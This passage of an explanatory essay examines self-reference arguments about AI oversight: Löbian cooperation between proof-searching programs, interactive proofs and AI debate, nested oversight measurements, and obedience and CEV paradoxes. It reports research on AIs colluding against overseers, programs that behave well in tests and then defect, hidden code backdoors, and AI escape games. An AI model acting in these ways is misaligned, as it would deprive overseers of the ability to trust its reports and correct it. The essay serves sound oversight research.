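Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies to any repeated game with computable payoffs. For every ε above 0, with probability 1, the players from some point on behave almost as in an equilibrium where nobody could gain more than ε by switching strategy. The players must know their own payoffs, observe every move and share an oracle, but they don't need to know each other's payoffs or assume that the others are rational. In matching pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round end up showing each side about half the time, although a player who maximises expected payoff never has to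 randomise.

The theorem doesn't establish how long this takes or which equilibrium the players reach. Defecting in every round is an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so players can predict each other very well and still do badly.

If the players don't know the game's rules, they may never learn them, because trying something new can look too dangerous. To address this, Wyeth and colleagues use Thompson sampling, in which a player repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. The probability that each player's strategy is within ε of the best reply then approaches 1, even if the players don't know at first that anyone else exists. Limit-computable strategies can achieve this in every computable game. But a player that acts on randomly chosen hypotheses may cause irreversible damage before it learns.

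### Beliefs about beliefs

Agents may also need to represent what others believe about them, and what others think they believe. The economist John Harsanyi called this an "infinite regress of reciprocal expectations". In the 1960s he proposed type spaces to deal with it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, 2015). A player's type determines a probability for each combination of the other players' actions and types.

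In an example from the encyclopedia, Ann chooses up or down, and Bob chooses left or right. Ann has only one possible type and Bob has two. Bob's first type is certain that Ann will choose up, and his second gives up a probability of 0.2. Ann has these probabilities for Bob:

| | Bob chooses left | Bob chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's first type | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bob's second type | 0.4 | 0.1 |

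Ann therefore assigns left a probability of 0.9. She thinks it equally likely that Bob is certain she will choose up and that he thinks the probability that she will is only 0.2. Ann has only one type, so Bob knows her beliefs whichever type he is, including that she assigns left a probability of 0.9. The types refer to one another in a loop, so a finite table determines the beliefs at every level, and the regress is harmless.

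In 1985, Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir constructed a larger type space. Under mild mathematical conditions, it contains every such hierarchy of probabilities whose levels agree with one another.

A more ambitious kind of model is impossible. Say that Bob *assumes* a statement about Ann if it is the strongest thing he believes about her, so that he considers possible exactly those states of Ann in which it is true. Now consider this sentence:

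> Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

If Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong, then what she thinks Bob assumes is true. She knows her own beliefs, so she can see this, and so she doesn't believe that his assumption is wrong. If she doesn't believe it's wrong, then what she thinks Bob assumes is false. She can see this too, so she does believe that his assumption is wrong. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so Ann and Bob can't have these beliefs if Ann is consistent and knows what she believes.

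Adam Brandenburger and H. Jerome Keisler proved in 2006 that if players can use first-order logic to reason about each other's beliefs, any model of those beliefs has a hole, meaning a statement that a player can think about but can't assume. Mertens and Zamir's type space doesn't conflict with this theorem, because being certain of a statement is weaker than assuming it, and the type space need not contain a type for every possible assumption. The theorem therefore rules out a model that includes every expressible assumption, but a model of two particular AIs needs to include only the beliefs those AIs might have.

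### Two programs that wait for each other

Programs that can read each other's code may not have to learn about each other by playing. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied a prisoner's dilemma that such programs play only once. If both players submit the same program, and it cooperates only with exact copies of itself, the programs cooperate and neither player gains by submitting a different one. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that this cooperation is fragile. Adding a comment to one copy's code is enough to make the programs defect.

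Critch considers a more tolerant program called FairBot. It searches for a proof, up to *k* characters long, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other if *k* is large enough, though it may seem that each would search for a proof that the other will cooperate, run out of proofs to check, and defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, and all of them initially got it wrong or gave an invalid argument.

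Let *p*(*k*) be the statement that FairBot, with limit *k*, cooperates with its copy. We can see from the code that if *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* characters, both programs find it and cooperate, so *p*(*k*) is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves "if *p* is provable, then *p*" also proves *p*. The same theorem that kept an agent from trusting its successor lets these programs cooperate. Mihály Bárász and colleagues used it in 2014 for agents that no computer could run, because they search through proofs of any length. Critch proved a version for limited searches, where the proof must fit within *k* characters.

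Critch's proof uses a statement L(*k*) that is equivalent to "if L(*k*) has a short proof, then *p*(*k*)". A proof is short if its length is below a limit that is much smaller than *k* but, for large *k*, far greater than the number of digits in *k*.

1. Suppose L(*k*) has a short proof. The system can check it, so there is also a fairly short proof that this proof exists.
2. Combining the two gives a proof of *p*(*k*), which for large *k* has fewer than *k* characters.
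3. Both programs find this proof and cooperate, so *p*(*k*) is true.
4. This shows that if L(*k*) has a short proof, then *p*(*k*). That is what L(*k*) states, so L(*k*) is true for every large *k*.
5. The argument so far is a single proof that covers every large *k*, and its length doesn't depend on *k*. Applying it to a particular *k* adds only about as many characters as it takes to write *k* a few times. For large enough *k*, L(*k*) therefore does have a short proof, and *p*(*k*) follows.

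The programs don't need an endless chain such as "I can prove that you can prove that I can prove", which would exceed any limit on proof length. Critch extends the result to programs that aren't identical, if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will and allows longer proofs when its opponent's code is longer.

### A machine-checked theory

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, formalize this theory in the proof checker Lean, in about 159,000 lines mostly written by language models. Earlier proofs assumed that checking a proof inside the system makes it longer only in proportion to its length. They prove a weaker bound for their system, a polynomial of degree 16, which is enough because the argument only requires checking proofs far shorter than *k*.

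They also settled an open problem about CupodBot and FairBot, which they call DupocBot. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot looks more generous than FairBot. Each finds a proof that the other will defect, by the same argument as before with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped.

Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" also shows what happens when FairBot meets CupodBot. The swap turns each program into the other and any proof into another proof of the same length. Suppose FairBot found a proof that CupodBot would cooperate. The swap would turn it into a proof that FairBot would defect, so CupodBot would find that proof and defect, making FairBot's proof wrong. A sound system allows no such proof, so FairBot's search fails, and by the same symmetry CupodBot's does too. FairBot therefore defects and CupodBot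 cooperates, although FairBot can't prove that CupodBot will cooperate.

Some cases remain open because one program would have to prove that another's search fails. Duclaux and colleagues consider a program that cooperates with everyone except CupodBot. It searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot and cooperates if it finds none. This program cooperates with FairBot, but FairBot can confirm this only by proving that a search of up to *k* characters will fail, and nobody knows whether that proof fits within *k* characters. No general method can always certify a failed search within the same limit, because a program could then search for a proof that it will defect, and do the opposite. Of the 78 pairings among twelve programs, 9 depend on unanswered questions of this kind.

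### When cooperation is collusion

Designers don't always want AIs to cooperate with each other. Suppose two AIs are assigned to report each other's misconduct. Each may gain by reporting the other, although both would prefer that neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation means colluding against the people in charge.

Duclaux and colleagues studied how collusion of this kind depends on what programs know about each other. In their model, a program receives a probability for each program its opponent might be, instead of seeing the opponent's code. It cooperates if the probabilities of the programs it would cooperate with add up to at least α. Transparency, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes. A simulation then makes programs with higher payoffs more common over time.

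With eight programs, α = 0.8, and information about how similarly the programs behave, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. With α = 0.5, the threshold for cooperation was 0.14 for information about behavior and 0.07 for information about how similar the programs' code looks. With α = 1, cooperation required full transparency.

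Information about an opponent's program helps only if it reveals what the program will do. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always switch to a program that looks the same to the opponent but takes any action the player wants, the stable outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game. For example, a program that can tell tests from real use can behave well in every test and then defect.

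The thresholds may not carry over to real systems. They come from eight simple programs, and language models can't usually prove what another model will do. Two of the pairings also depend on the unanswered questions about failed searches, and the results assume that FairBot doesn't find the missing proofs. If it does, high transparency still supports full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. Even so, two goals conflict in the model, because AIs that must keep commitments to one another benefit from seeing how the others work, while AIs that are meant to report one another may be safer with less of that information.

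### The verdicts

| Argument | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents can't both predict each other (matching pennies) | Goes through only against a universal or exact version | They can't both be certain of the other's choice and right. They can both know the correct probabilities. |
| Rational players can't learn to predict each other (Nachbar, Foster and Young) | Dissolved at a price | Players with a shared reflective oracle can learn, but with no limit on how long it takes. |
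| Beliefs about beliefs never end (Harsanyi) | Not a self-reference argument | The hierarchy is endless but harmless, since a finite table can determine every level. |
| No model contains every assumption (Brandenburger and Keisler) | Goes through only against a universal or exact version | A model of particular agents can leave out assumptions that they don't make. |
| Programs that wait for each other's proof never cooperate | Dissolved at a price | Löb's theorem provides the proof, but the programs need each other's code and a long enough search, and the same method can support collusion. |

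## Does checking AIs with other AIs lead to an endless regress?

People can't review everything a fast AI system does, so many safety plans have other AIs do some of the reviewing. Those AIs may also make mistakes, or collude like the programs in the previous section, so they seem to need checking too. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016) collects several versions of this worry. Whoever checks a proof may make a mistake, so a second checker has to check the first, a third the second, and eventually there are no checkers left. Yampolskiy concludes that more checking brings us closer to certainty but never gets us there. The chain also typically ends with a single human, whose mind nobody knows how to verify.

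The regress argument shows only that we can't have complete certainty, which is also true of bridges and medicines. A stronger argument would have to show that adding supervisors doesn't help.

### A tower of supervisors

Gumbau Mezquita tries to prove in his Theorem 8 that checking AIs with other AIs leads to an endless regress. In his supervisory tower, M₀ is the AI that people want to control, M₁ checks M₀, M₂ checks M₁, and so on. He assumes that every supervisor can run arbitrary programs and keeps modifying itself by a disruptive rule, roughly one that turns some safe programs into unsafe ones. He then applies his Theorem 7, on self-modification, to each supervisor and concludes that no algorithm can certify that the supervisor will stay reliable. Adding another supervisor leaves the same problem one level up. If the tower is finite, nothing checks the top supervisor, and even an infinite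 tower has no level where certification becomes possible.

The proof repeats a mistake from an earlier section. Theorem 7 rules out a procedure that is right about every program, but each supervisor in the tower is one particular program.

Engineers can also freeze a supervisor, and by Gumbau Mezquita's own Corollary 4, lasting certification remains possible for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. A frozen supervisor can still check a changing system if each new version needs approval before it runs. Gumbau Mezquita considers a design of this kind, in which the AI must supply a proof of safety, and objects that the repeated checks have no general guarantee of correctness. But a sound proof checker, like the proof-based gates in an earlier section, errs only by rejecting some safe changes.

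His other premise is meant to rule out simple checkers. He argues that a supervisor weaker than the system it checks sees only a limited part of that system's behaviour, so the system can misbehave elsewhere. He concludes that only a general AI can adequately supervise a general AI. This argument fairly describes a supervisor that only watches outputs on a fixed list of inputs, but it doesn't apply to one that can demand evidence from the system it is checking.

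### How a weak checker can test a strong prover

Suppose a powerful computer reports that 8,633 is not prime. It may have searched for a long time, but it only has to send the factors 89 and 97, which anybody can multiply to check. The factors are a short certificate, evidence that is easy to check even if it was hard to find. The checker doesn't have to trust the computer or be able to repeat its search.

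Some claims have no known short certificate, but a checker can test them by asking questions to which it already knows the answers. *Complexity Theory* (Mennicke, 2026) gives an example with two networks of points joined by lines. The networks count as the same if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. That relabelling is a short certificate that they are the same, but there doesn't seem to be a short certificate that they are different.

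Let network 1 be a chain, A–B–C–D, and let network 2 be a star, in which B, C and D are each joined to A. A prover claims that these are different. The exchange goes as follows:

1. The checker secretly flips a coin, which selects network 2.
2. It shuffles the labels, so that A, B and D are now each joined to C, and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover recognises a star and answers "network 2".
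4. The checker compares this with its coin flip and accepts the answer.

If the two networks were the same, the shuffled copy would contain no information about the coin. However intelligent the prover was, it could only guess, and it would be right half the time. A false claim that the networks differ would survive 20 rounds with probability 1/2²⁰, less than one in a million. The method also works for networks too large for the checker to compare, because the checker only has to flip coins, shuffle labels and keep the coin flips secret.

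This is an interactive proof, an idea that Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in the mid-1980s, according to the lecture notes *IP = PSPACE*. Adi Shamir proved the theorem in that title, which says that two classes of problems are the same. IP is the class of problems for which a checker can test a "yes" answer by such an exchange in polynomial time. PSPACE is the class that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. For example, a checker that can't play Go well could test the claim that the first player can force a win in a version of Go with a limited number of moves.

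Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2020), in *MIP\*=RE*, proved that a checker can test the claim that a given program halts by questioning several provers that share entangled quantum particles. *RE-completeness of entangled constraint satisfaction problems* (2024) explains that the checker runs in polynomial time and the provers can't communicate with each other. If the program halts, the provers can always convince the checker, and if it doesn't, they succeed at most half the time. This is compatible with Turing's theorem because the checker doesn't settle the question alone, but relies on provers with unlimited computing power.

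A claim that a program never does harm resembles a claim that it never halts, and Ji and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover claims of that kind. *MIPco=coRE* (2025) proves the corresponding result for them, using a different mathematical model of entanglement. Both theorems refute the general principle that a checker must be as powerful as whatever it checks, though neither is a practical plan, because nobody can build the provers with unlimited power that they assume.

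### Debate

Shamir's theorem applies to precisely defined computations, but whether a contract is fair depends on human judgement, which has no formula that a checker could use. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that the theorem doesn't carry over to computations that consult such a judgement as a black box, whereas the corresponding theorem about debate does.

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate*, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a human judge decides who wins. One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose the question is how many primes there are from 0 to 15. The answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but one AI, Alice, claims seven. She has to split the range in half and say how many primes are in each half. The other AI, Bob, picks a half where her count is wrong, and she has to do the same with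 that half.

| Range in dispute | Alice's number | True number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

The judge only has to check that Alice's numbers add up at each step and that 15 is 3 times 5. If Alice had told the truth from the start, Bob would have had no false half to choose. A debate about the numbers below 2¹⁰⁰, of which there are more than 10³⁰, would take only 100 steps.

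Each argument in this debate calls for another, as in the regress, but every step halves the range, so the debate must end at a claim the judge can check. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play, a polynomial-time judge can settle any problem in PSPACE through debate.

In their proof, the debaters have unlimited computing power. In practice, debate also depends on what they call its central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Chen and colleagues add that the two AIs need equal abilities and an incentive to oppose each other, and that one of them must be truthful. The method fails if both prefer to deceive the judge together.

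Later versions of debate reduce the work. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates in which the honest side needs little more effort than solving the problem takes, and the number of human judgements stays fixed however large the task is. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how little of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose the disputed calculation has about a million (2²⁰) elementary operations, each with two inputs. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob points to one he considers wrong. The judge reads 23 bits: 20 to find out which operation Bob means, one for its result and two for its inputs. This figure again assumes that the debaters have unlimited power, so Bob can always find the mistake.

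### Arguments too tangled to judge

A real debater may know that an argument contains a mistake without being able to find it. Beth Barnes described this problem in 2020 after tests with human debaters and judges. There was no fix at the time, according to BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update*.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating before a judge. Alice multiplies two secret primes of 500 digits each and claims that the product is itself prime. A quick test shows Bob that it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Alice then splits all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob can't tell which, and neither can Alice if she has forgotten the primes. Bob picks a range, Alice splits it again, and they repeat this until one number is left, which almost certainly isn't a factor. The judge then decides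 for Alice, although both debaters know she is wrong.

The 2023 protocol avoids this by making the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument in this form can be far too long to write, even when the AIs' own version is short.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead changes what Bob has to do. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. Alice must then pick a probability she considers wrong and state whether it is too high or too low. Her reward increases with the size of the error she correctly identifies. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities as the standard.

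If exactly one of ten claims is false and nobody knows which, Bob gives each a 90 percent probability. Alice will probably pick a true claim, so Bob is off by only 0.1. If she does the same in the next round, his error is at most about 0.01. She therefore earns almost nothing, and Bob wins without finding the false claim.

The drawback is that Bob can also defeat some good arguments by doubting many of their parts a little. An honest Alice is sure to win only if she knows whether each of her smaller claims is true and her argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ · ε, for some modest number ρ.

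Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug found it effective, and the question is whether a majority did. The answer changes only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that the answer changes is at most 4 percent, even if the errors are correlated. An argument with 1,000 steps that must all be right is much more fragile. Even if each step has only a 0.1 percent chance of error, the argument could fail every time, because there could always be exactly one wrong step.

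When every workable argument for a true claim is unstable, the protocol rejects the claim. This errs on the side of safety, since an honest Bob can still defeat false arguments on average. But the reward guaranteed to an honest Alice shrinks with each level of the debate. With ρ = 4 and a depth of ten, the guaranteed reward is 1/4¹¹, or about one four-millionth, and Bob needs enough computing power to keep his own errors below that. His work also grows exponentially with the number of claims per step. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the first version's definition of stability that had invalidated the main theorem.

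A similar condition removes the need for a second debater. Chen and colleagues consider computations whose result stays the same even if a small share of the human judgements in them are wrong. Suppose a result changes only if more than 1 percent of the judgements are wrong. If the result has been changed, a checker who compares 500 randomly chosen judgements with real human answers has less than a 1 percent chance of missing every wrong one, whether the computation used ten thousand judgements or ten million. The full protocol also has to stop the prover from changing its answers after it learns which judgements the checker will examine. Spot checks aren't enough if the result depends on every judgement, and earlier work by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan shows that no such method works for all computations.

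### A small checker that vouches for a large one

In mathematical software, a checker has approved something much larger than itself. *A self-verifying theorem prover*, Jared Davis's 2009 dissertation, describes Milawa, a program with eleven levels of proof checker. Level 1 accepts only elementary steps of logic. Each higher level accepts larger steps, so proofs are shorter, and Level 11 resembles a full theorem prover, which can find proofs as well as check them.

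Davis used Level 11, without trusting it, to find proofs that the higher levels are faithful, meaning that any statement they accept has a Level 1 proof. Level 1 checked the proof about Level 2, Level 2 could then check the proof about Level 3, and so on. Moore points out in *Milawa* that nobody has to write out the Level 1 proof of each later theorem, because Davis proved that it exists. Myreen and Davis (2011) report in *A Verified Runtime for a Verified Theorem Prover* that the Level 1 checker has 800 lines of code and the theorem prover has 100,000. The proofs that connect them contain 13,000 theorems and take up 8 gigabytes.

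Level 1 proves only that the higher levels add nothing it couldn't have proved itself. It never proves that its own logic is correct, so this doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem. People trust Level 1 for other reasons, such as having read its 800 lines. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) also provides evidence that Level 1 is sound, down to the machine code that runs it.

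A second, independent checker is another reason for trust, because a false theorem would have to get past two programs with different code. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents such a checker for Lean. It can check all of Lean's main mathematical library and runs 20 to 50 percent slower than the original.

### How errors add up

The regress reduces to an argument by induction, which needs a trusted first overseer and a reason to believe that each trustworthy overseer approves only a trustworthy successor. In Milawa, that reason is a proof, so trust doesn't weaken from one level to the next, but each step can fail when AIs oversee stronger AIs.

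Let *p*ₙ be the probability that level *n* goes wrong even though every level before it was sound. The probability that all *N* levels are sound is then

(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) ⋯ (1 − *p*_N).

If each level has a 1 percent chance of failing, the chance that all 20 levels work is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, which leaves an 18 percent chance that at least one fails. With 69 levels, the chance of a failure is about one half. To keep the total risk over 20 levels below 1 percent, the risk at each level has to be about 0.05 percent.

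The total risk can stay small even if the chain of checks goes on forever. If the risk is 1 percent at the first level and halves at each level after that, the total never exceeds 2 percent. Halving the risk each time would be difficult, because later levels involve more capable systems and would need better checks.

In Yampolskiy's chain, by contrast, the additional checkers all examine the same piece of work. Adding checkers makes the result safer if they miss errors independently. If three checkers each miss 1 percent of errors, for example, only one error in a million gets past all three. But AIs trained on similar data may overlook the same errors, and then the second and third checkers add little.

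### Measurements of nested oversight

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how well a chain of AI overseers might work. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini". In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer among them. In Debate, a judge has to pick the right side. In Backdoor Code, one model hides harmful behaviour in a program and another inspects it. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it.

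They used the results to give each model an Elo rating in each role. In this system, which comes from chess, a player with a 400-point lead should win about 10 games out of 11. They then fitted lines relating these ratings to a model's general ability, as measured by its Elo rating on a public leaderboard.

In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so Engels and colleagues multiply the steps' probabilities of success. Using more steps makes each one easier but adds chances to fail. The following examples use their formula for a final model 400 points above the first overseer, assuming that each extra point of general ability adds one point in the game.

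| Overseer's advantage against an equally able opponent | Steps | Success per step | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 9% | 9% |
| None | 2 | 24% | 6% |
| 400 points | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 400 points | 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 400 points | 4 | 85% | 52% |

Without an advantage, an intermediate overseer makes things worse. With one, two steps are better than one, but four are worse than two.

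Engels and colleagues estimate that, with the best number of steps and a gap of 400 points, the success rates in their four games are 51.7 percent for Debate, 13.5 percent for Mafia, 10.0 percent for Backdoor Code and 9.4 percent for Wargames. Wider gaps lower these rates. The Debate result is close to chance, because a judge who guesses is right half the time.

These numbers are far below what anyone would accept for a dangerous system, but they are rough. Engels and colleagues measured only single steps and calculated the rest by assuming that failures at different steps are independent. The researchers prompted the models to play villains, and many of the hidden backdoors would have been obvious to a person. The fitted lines do suggest looking for a method of oversight in which the task favours the overseer and extra ability helps the overseer more than its opponent.

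Newer work hasn't replaced these estimates with field data. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) simulates chains of five layers in which each layer's corrections further hide how poor the original work was, but the simulation only tests the model's own assumptions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments in which human and AI judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single AI that argued for the wrong answer half the time. When humans took the AI's role as adviser, many of the judges' mistakes came from the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) still calls the evidence for debate mainly theoretical.

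### Who judges at the bottom

All these methods of AI oversight end with human judgement. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the AI researcher Sam Bowman describes the hope that every answer people rely on will come down to something a human fully understands. Yampolskiy objected that nobody can verify the human. But we can find out how often judges are wrong without looking inside their minds, by testing them on questions with known answers, as researchers already do in debate experiments.

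Such tests can't settle everything. If most people find confident explanations more convincing than hesitant ones, AIs trained by debate will learn to sound confident, and adding more debates or more levels won't correct this. There is also no answer key for testing a judge on questions about what is fair or kind. Layers of overseers can preserve the judgement they start from, with more or less loss, but they can't improve it.

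### The verdicts

| Argument | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Every verifier needs a verifier (Yampolskiy) | Not a self-reference argument | The chain can end in a checker that people trust for other reasons. What remains is a chance of error. |
| No tower of supervisors gives a certificate (Gumbau Mezquita, Theorem 8) | Goes through only against a universal or exact version | It relies on a theorem about all programs. A frozen checker can be much weaker than the system it checks if that system has to supply the evidence. |
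| Tangled arguments defeat debate (Barnes) | Not a self-reference argument | The obstacle is the computing power it takes to find a flaw. Prover-estimator debate avoids it for stable arguments. |
| Nested oversight loses trust at each level (Engels and colleagues) | Not a self-reference argument | Errors accumulate, and how fast they do so depends on the task and the overseers. |

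## Is it circular to define good behaviour by what people would approve?

Some proposals put human judgement into the AI's goal instead of adding overseers. One such goal is to do whatever people command, and another is to do what people would approve of after ideal reflection. Both goals can refer to themselves, because a command can be about obeying commands, and what people approve of can depend on what the AI tells them.

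A self-referential definition can fail by allowing no consistent answer, as with "this sentence is false", or by allowing more than one and not determining which is right, as with "this sentence is true". Defining good behaviour as obedience leads to the first problem, and defining it by what people would approve leads mostly to the second.

### The command "Disobey!"

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) distinguishes four kinds of control using the example of a self-driving car. Under explicit control, a car told to stop does so immediately, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it stops at the gym without waiting for a command, because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout.

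To show that explicit control is impossible, Yampolskiy gives the AI the command "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it has done what the command required.

This is a real contradiction of the liar type. We can think of a command as sorting the AI's possible actions into those that comply and those that don't. "Disobey!" would have to count an action *a* as complying exactly when it doesn't comply:

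complies(*a*) = not complies(*a*).

Negation swaps yes and no, so it has no fixed point. This sorting therefore doesn't exist, and no AI can obey everything phrased as a command.

Yampolskiy contrasts this with a command that is merely impossible, such as "draw a four-sided triangle". Every action clearly fails to comply with that command. The distinction makes no difference to an AI that must obey every command, because it can't draw the triangle either. It also can't obey two passengers who shout "left" and "right" at the same moment.

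A small exception deals with all three cases. The AI carries out a command only if the command describes a physical result or refers to earlier commands, and only if some available action complies without breaking another command. Otherwise, it reports that it can't comply. This AI can still obey "Cancel my last order", which refers to an earlier command, but it answers "Disobey!" with an error message because that command refers to itself. It then stops the car the next time somebody asks. Yampolskiy calls an AI that fails the paradoxical order "uncontrolled", but this one still follows every order that anybody could want it to follow.

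Commands that are clear but dangerous are a more serious problem and call for a larger exception. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) models an assistant that normally obeys but may override a command to protect the leader. The leader gives up some control under this arrangement, and Yampolskiy is right that control and protection can conflict. But that conflict is about whose judgement should prevail, and it would exist even if nobody could give the command "Disobey!"

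### Coherent extrapolated volition

An AI that may override commands needs another standard for what to do. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition, meaning what he would choose if he knew the facts, is to take box B.

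Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, extends this to all of humanity. The AI works out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and it acts where their wishes agree.

Sometimes there is no answer to what a person would approve. Suppose you wouldn't want a banana tomorrow if you got one, but would complain if you didn't. Yudkowsky calls this "muddle", and it has the same structure as the program Contrary. When a problem is too muddled or unpredictable, the AI is supposed to leave it open, call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess. A checker that answers "don't know" avoids the problem in the same way.

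The circularity objection concerns a different part of the definition, which says that wishes should be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill. To decide whether to count the hatred, the AI has to ask which of his desires Fred would want counted, but the answer depends on which of those desires the AI consults.

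Yudkowsky proposes starting with a procedure that doesn't depend on the answer. "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum", he writes, so programmers must first write an "initial dynamic", D₀, a procedure for extrapolating wishes that is precise enough to run as it stands. The AI uses D₀ to work out which procedure people would prefer, D₁. It then uses D₁ to choose D₂, and so on until the AI chooses the same procedure it is already using. Each procedure depends only on the one before, so the definition isn't circular.

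But where the series ends can depend on where it starts. Suppose 100 people have to choose a voting rule, and 60 prefer a simple majority while 40 prefer a two-thirds majority. If they start with a simple majority, a proposal to require two thirds gets 40 votes and fails. If they start with two thirds, a proposal to switch to a simple majority gets 60 votes and also fails. Whichever rule they start with stays in place, although the people and their preferences are the same in both cases.

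Yudkowsky saw this problem. He notes that compromise is almost impossible to get rid of if people have to compromise on how to do so, and he wants the initial dynamic to avoid such one-way steps. He acknowledges that different starting procedures may lead to different "self-consistent attractors" and accepts this as long as people end up somewhere good to live. But judging whether they have requires a standard of "good" that doesn't come from the procedure itself.

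CEV contains another loop, because it predicts what people will later regret and its own output helps determine that future. Yudkowsky writes that he is still working out how to keep this from becoming an infinite recursion. As with other forecasts that change what they forecast, more than one answer can be self-consistent.

### A person with unlimited time

Defining a goal by a procedure for finding it is called indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Indirect decision theory*, the utility of a world *w* is

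U(*w*) = how good I would judge *w* to be after an idealised process of reflection.

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) makes such a definition precise. It describes a particular person mathematically and places that person in an imaginary setting with enormous computing power and as much time as necessary. The AI's goal is whatever the person finally writes down. The AI doesn't have to run this process, only to reason about its result, much as mathematicians prove things about calculations too long to carry out. Christiano thought this was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously have terrible consequences, but he didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

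The definition isn't circular if the imaginary person receives nothing from the AI. It becomes circular if she bases her answer on a prediction of what the AI will do, because the AI's actions depend on her answer. The AI might then favour behaviour that leads her to write down an easy goal. Designers can prevent this by isolating her, but then she can't learn from the AI.

The word "idealised" could also make the definition circular. If good behaviour is whatever good judges approve of, and good judges are those who approve of good behaviour, then any behaviour counts as good once we pick judges who like it. Christiano avoids this by specifying the person and the setting without using the word "good". But the designers then have to choose both, and a different person might write down a different goal.

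### Humans consulting HCH

Christiano later proposed a simpler ideal in *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018). He imagines that a man named Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", so the acronym contains itself. Christiano called HCH the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely.

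A reader asked how this process ever ends. If Hugh passes each question to the machine unchanged, every copy of him does the same, and nobody works on an answer. There are three ways to make the definition well-founded or at least consistent.

With a shrinking budget, each question comes with a number, and whoever receives it may ask the machine only questions with smaller numbers. A copy who receives a question numbered 0 has to answer alone. The answers at each level then follow from those at the level below, so there is exactly one result. Suppose there are ten levels, and each copy may think for a day and ask ten questions. There are then 1,111,111,111 copies, who think for about three million years in total. Christiano guessed that such a group could get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least if copies could also pass along references to earlier work. The reader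 who had suggested these numbers doubted it, because one day isn't enough for anyone to become fluent in calculus.

We can take the limit of the answers as the number of levels grows, but this limit may not exist. If Hugh would answer "yes" on his own but always gives the opposite of the machine's answer when he sees it, the answers at successive levels alternate between "yes" and "no" forever.

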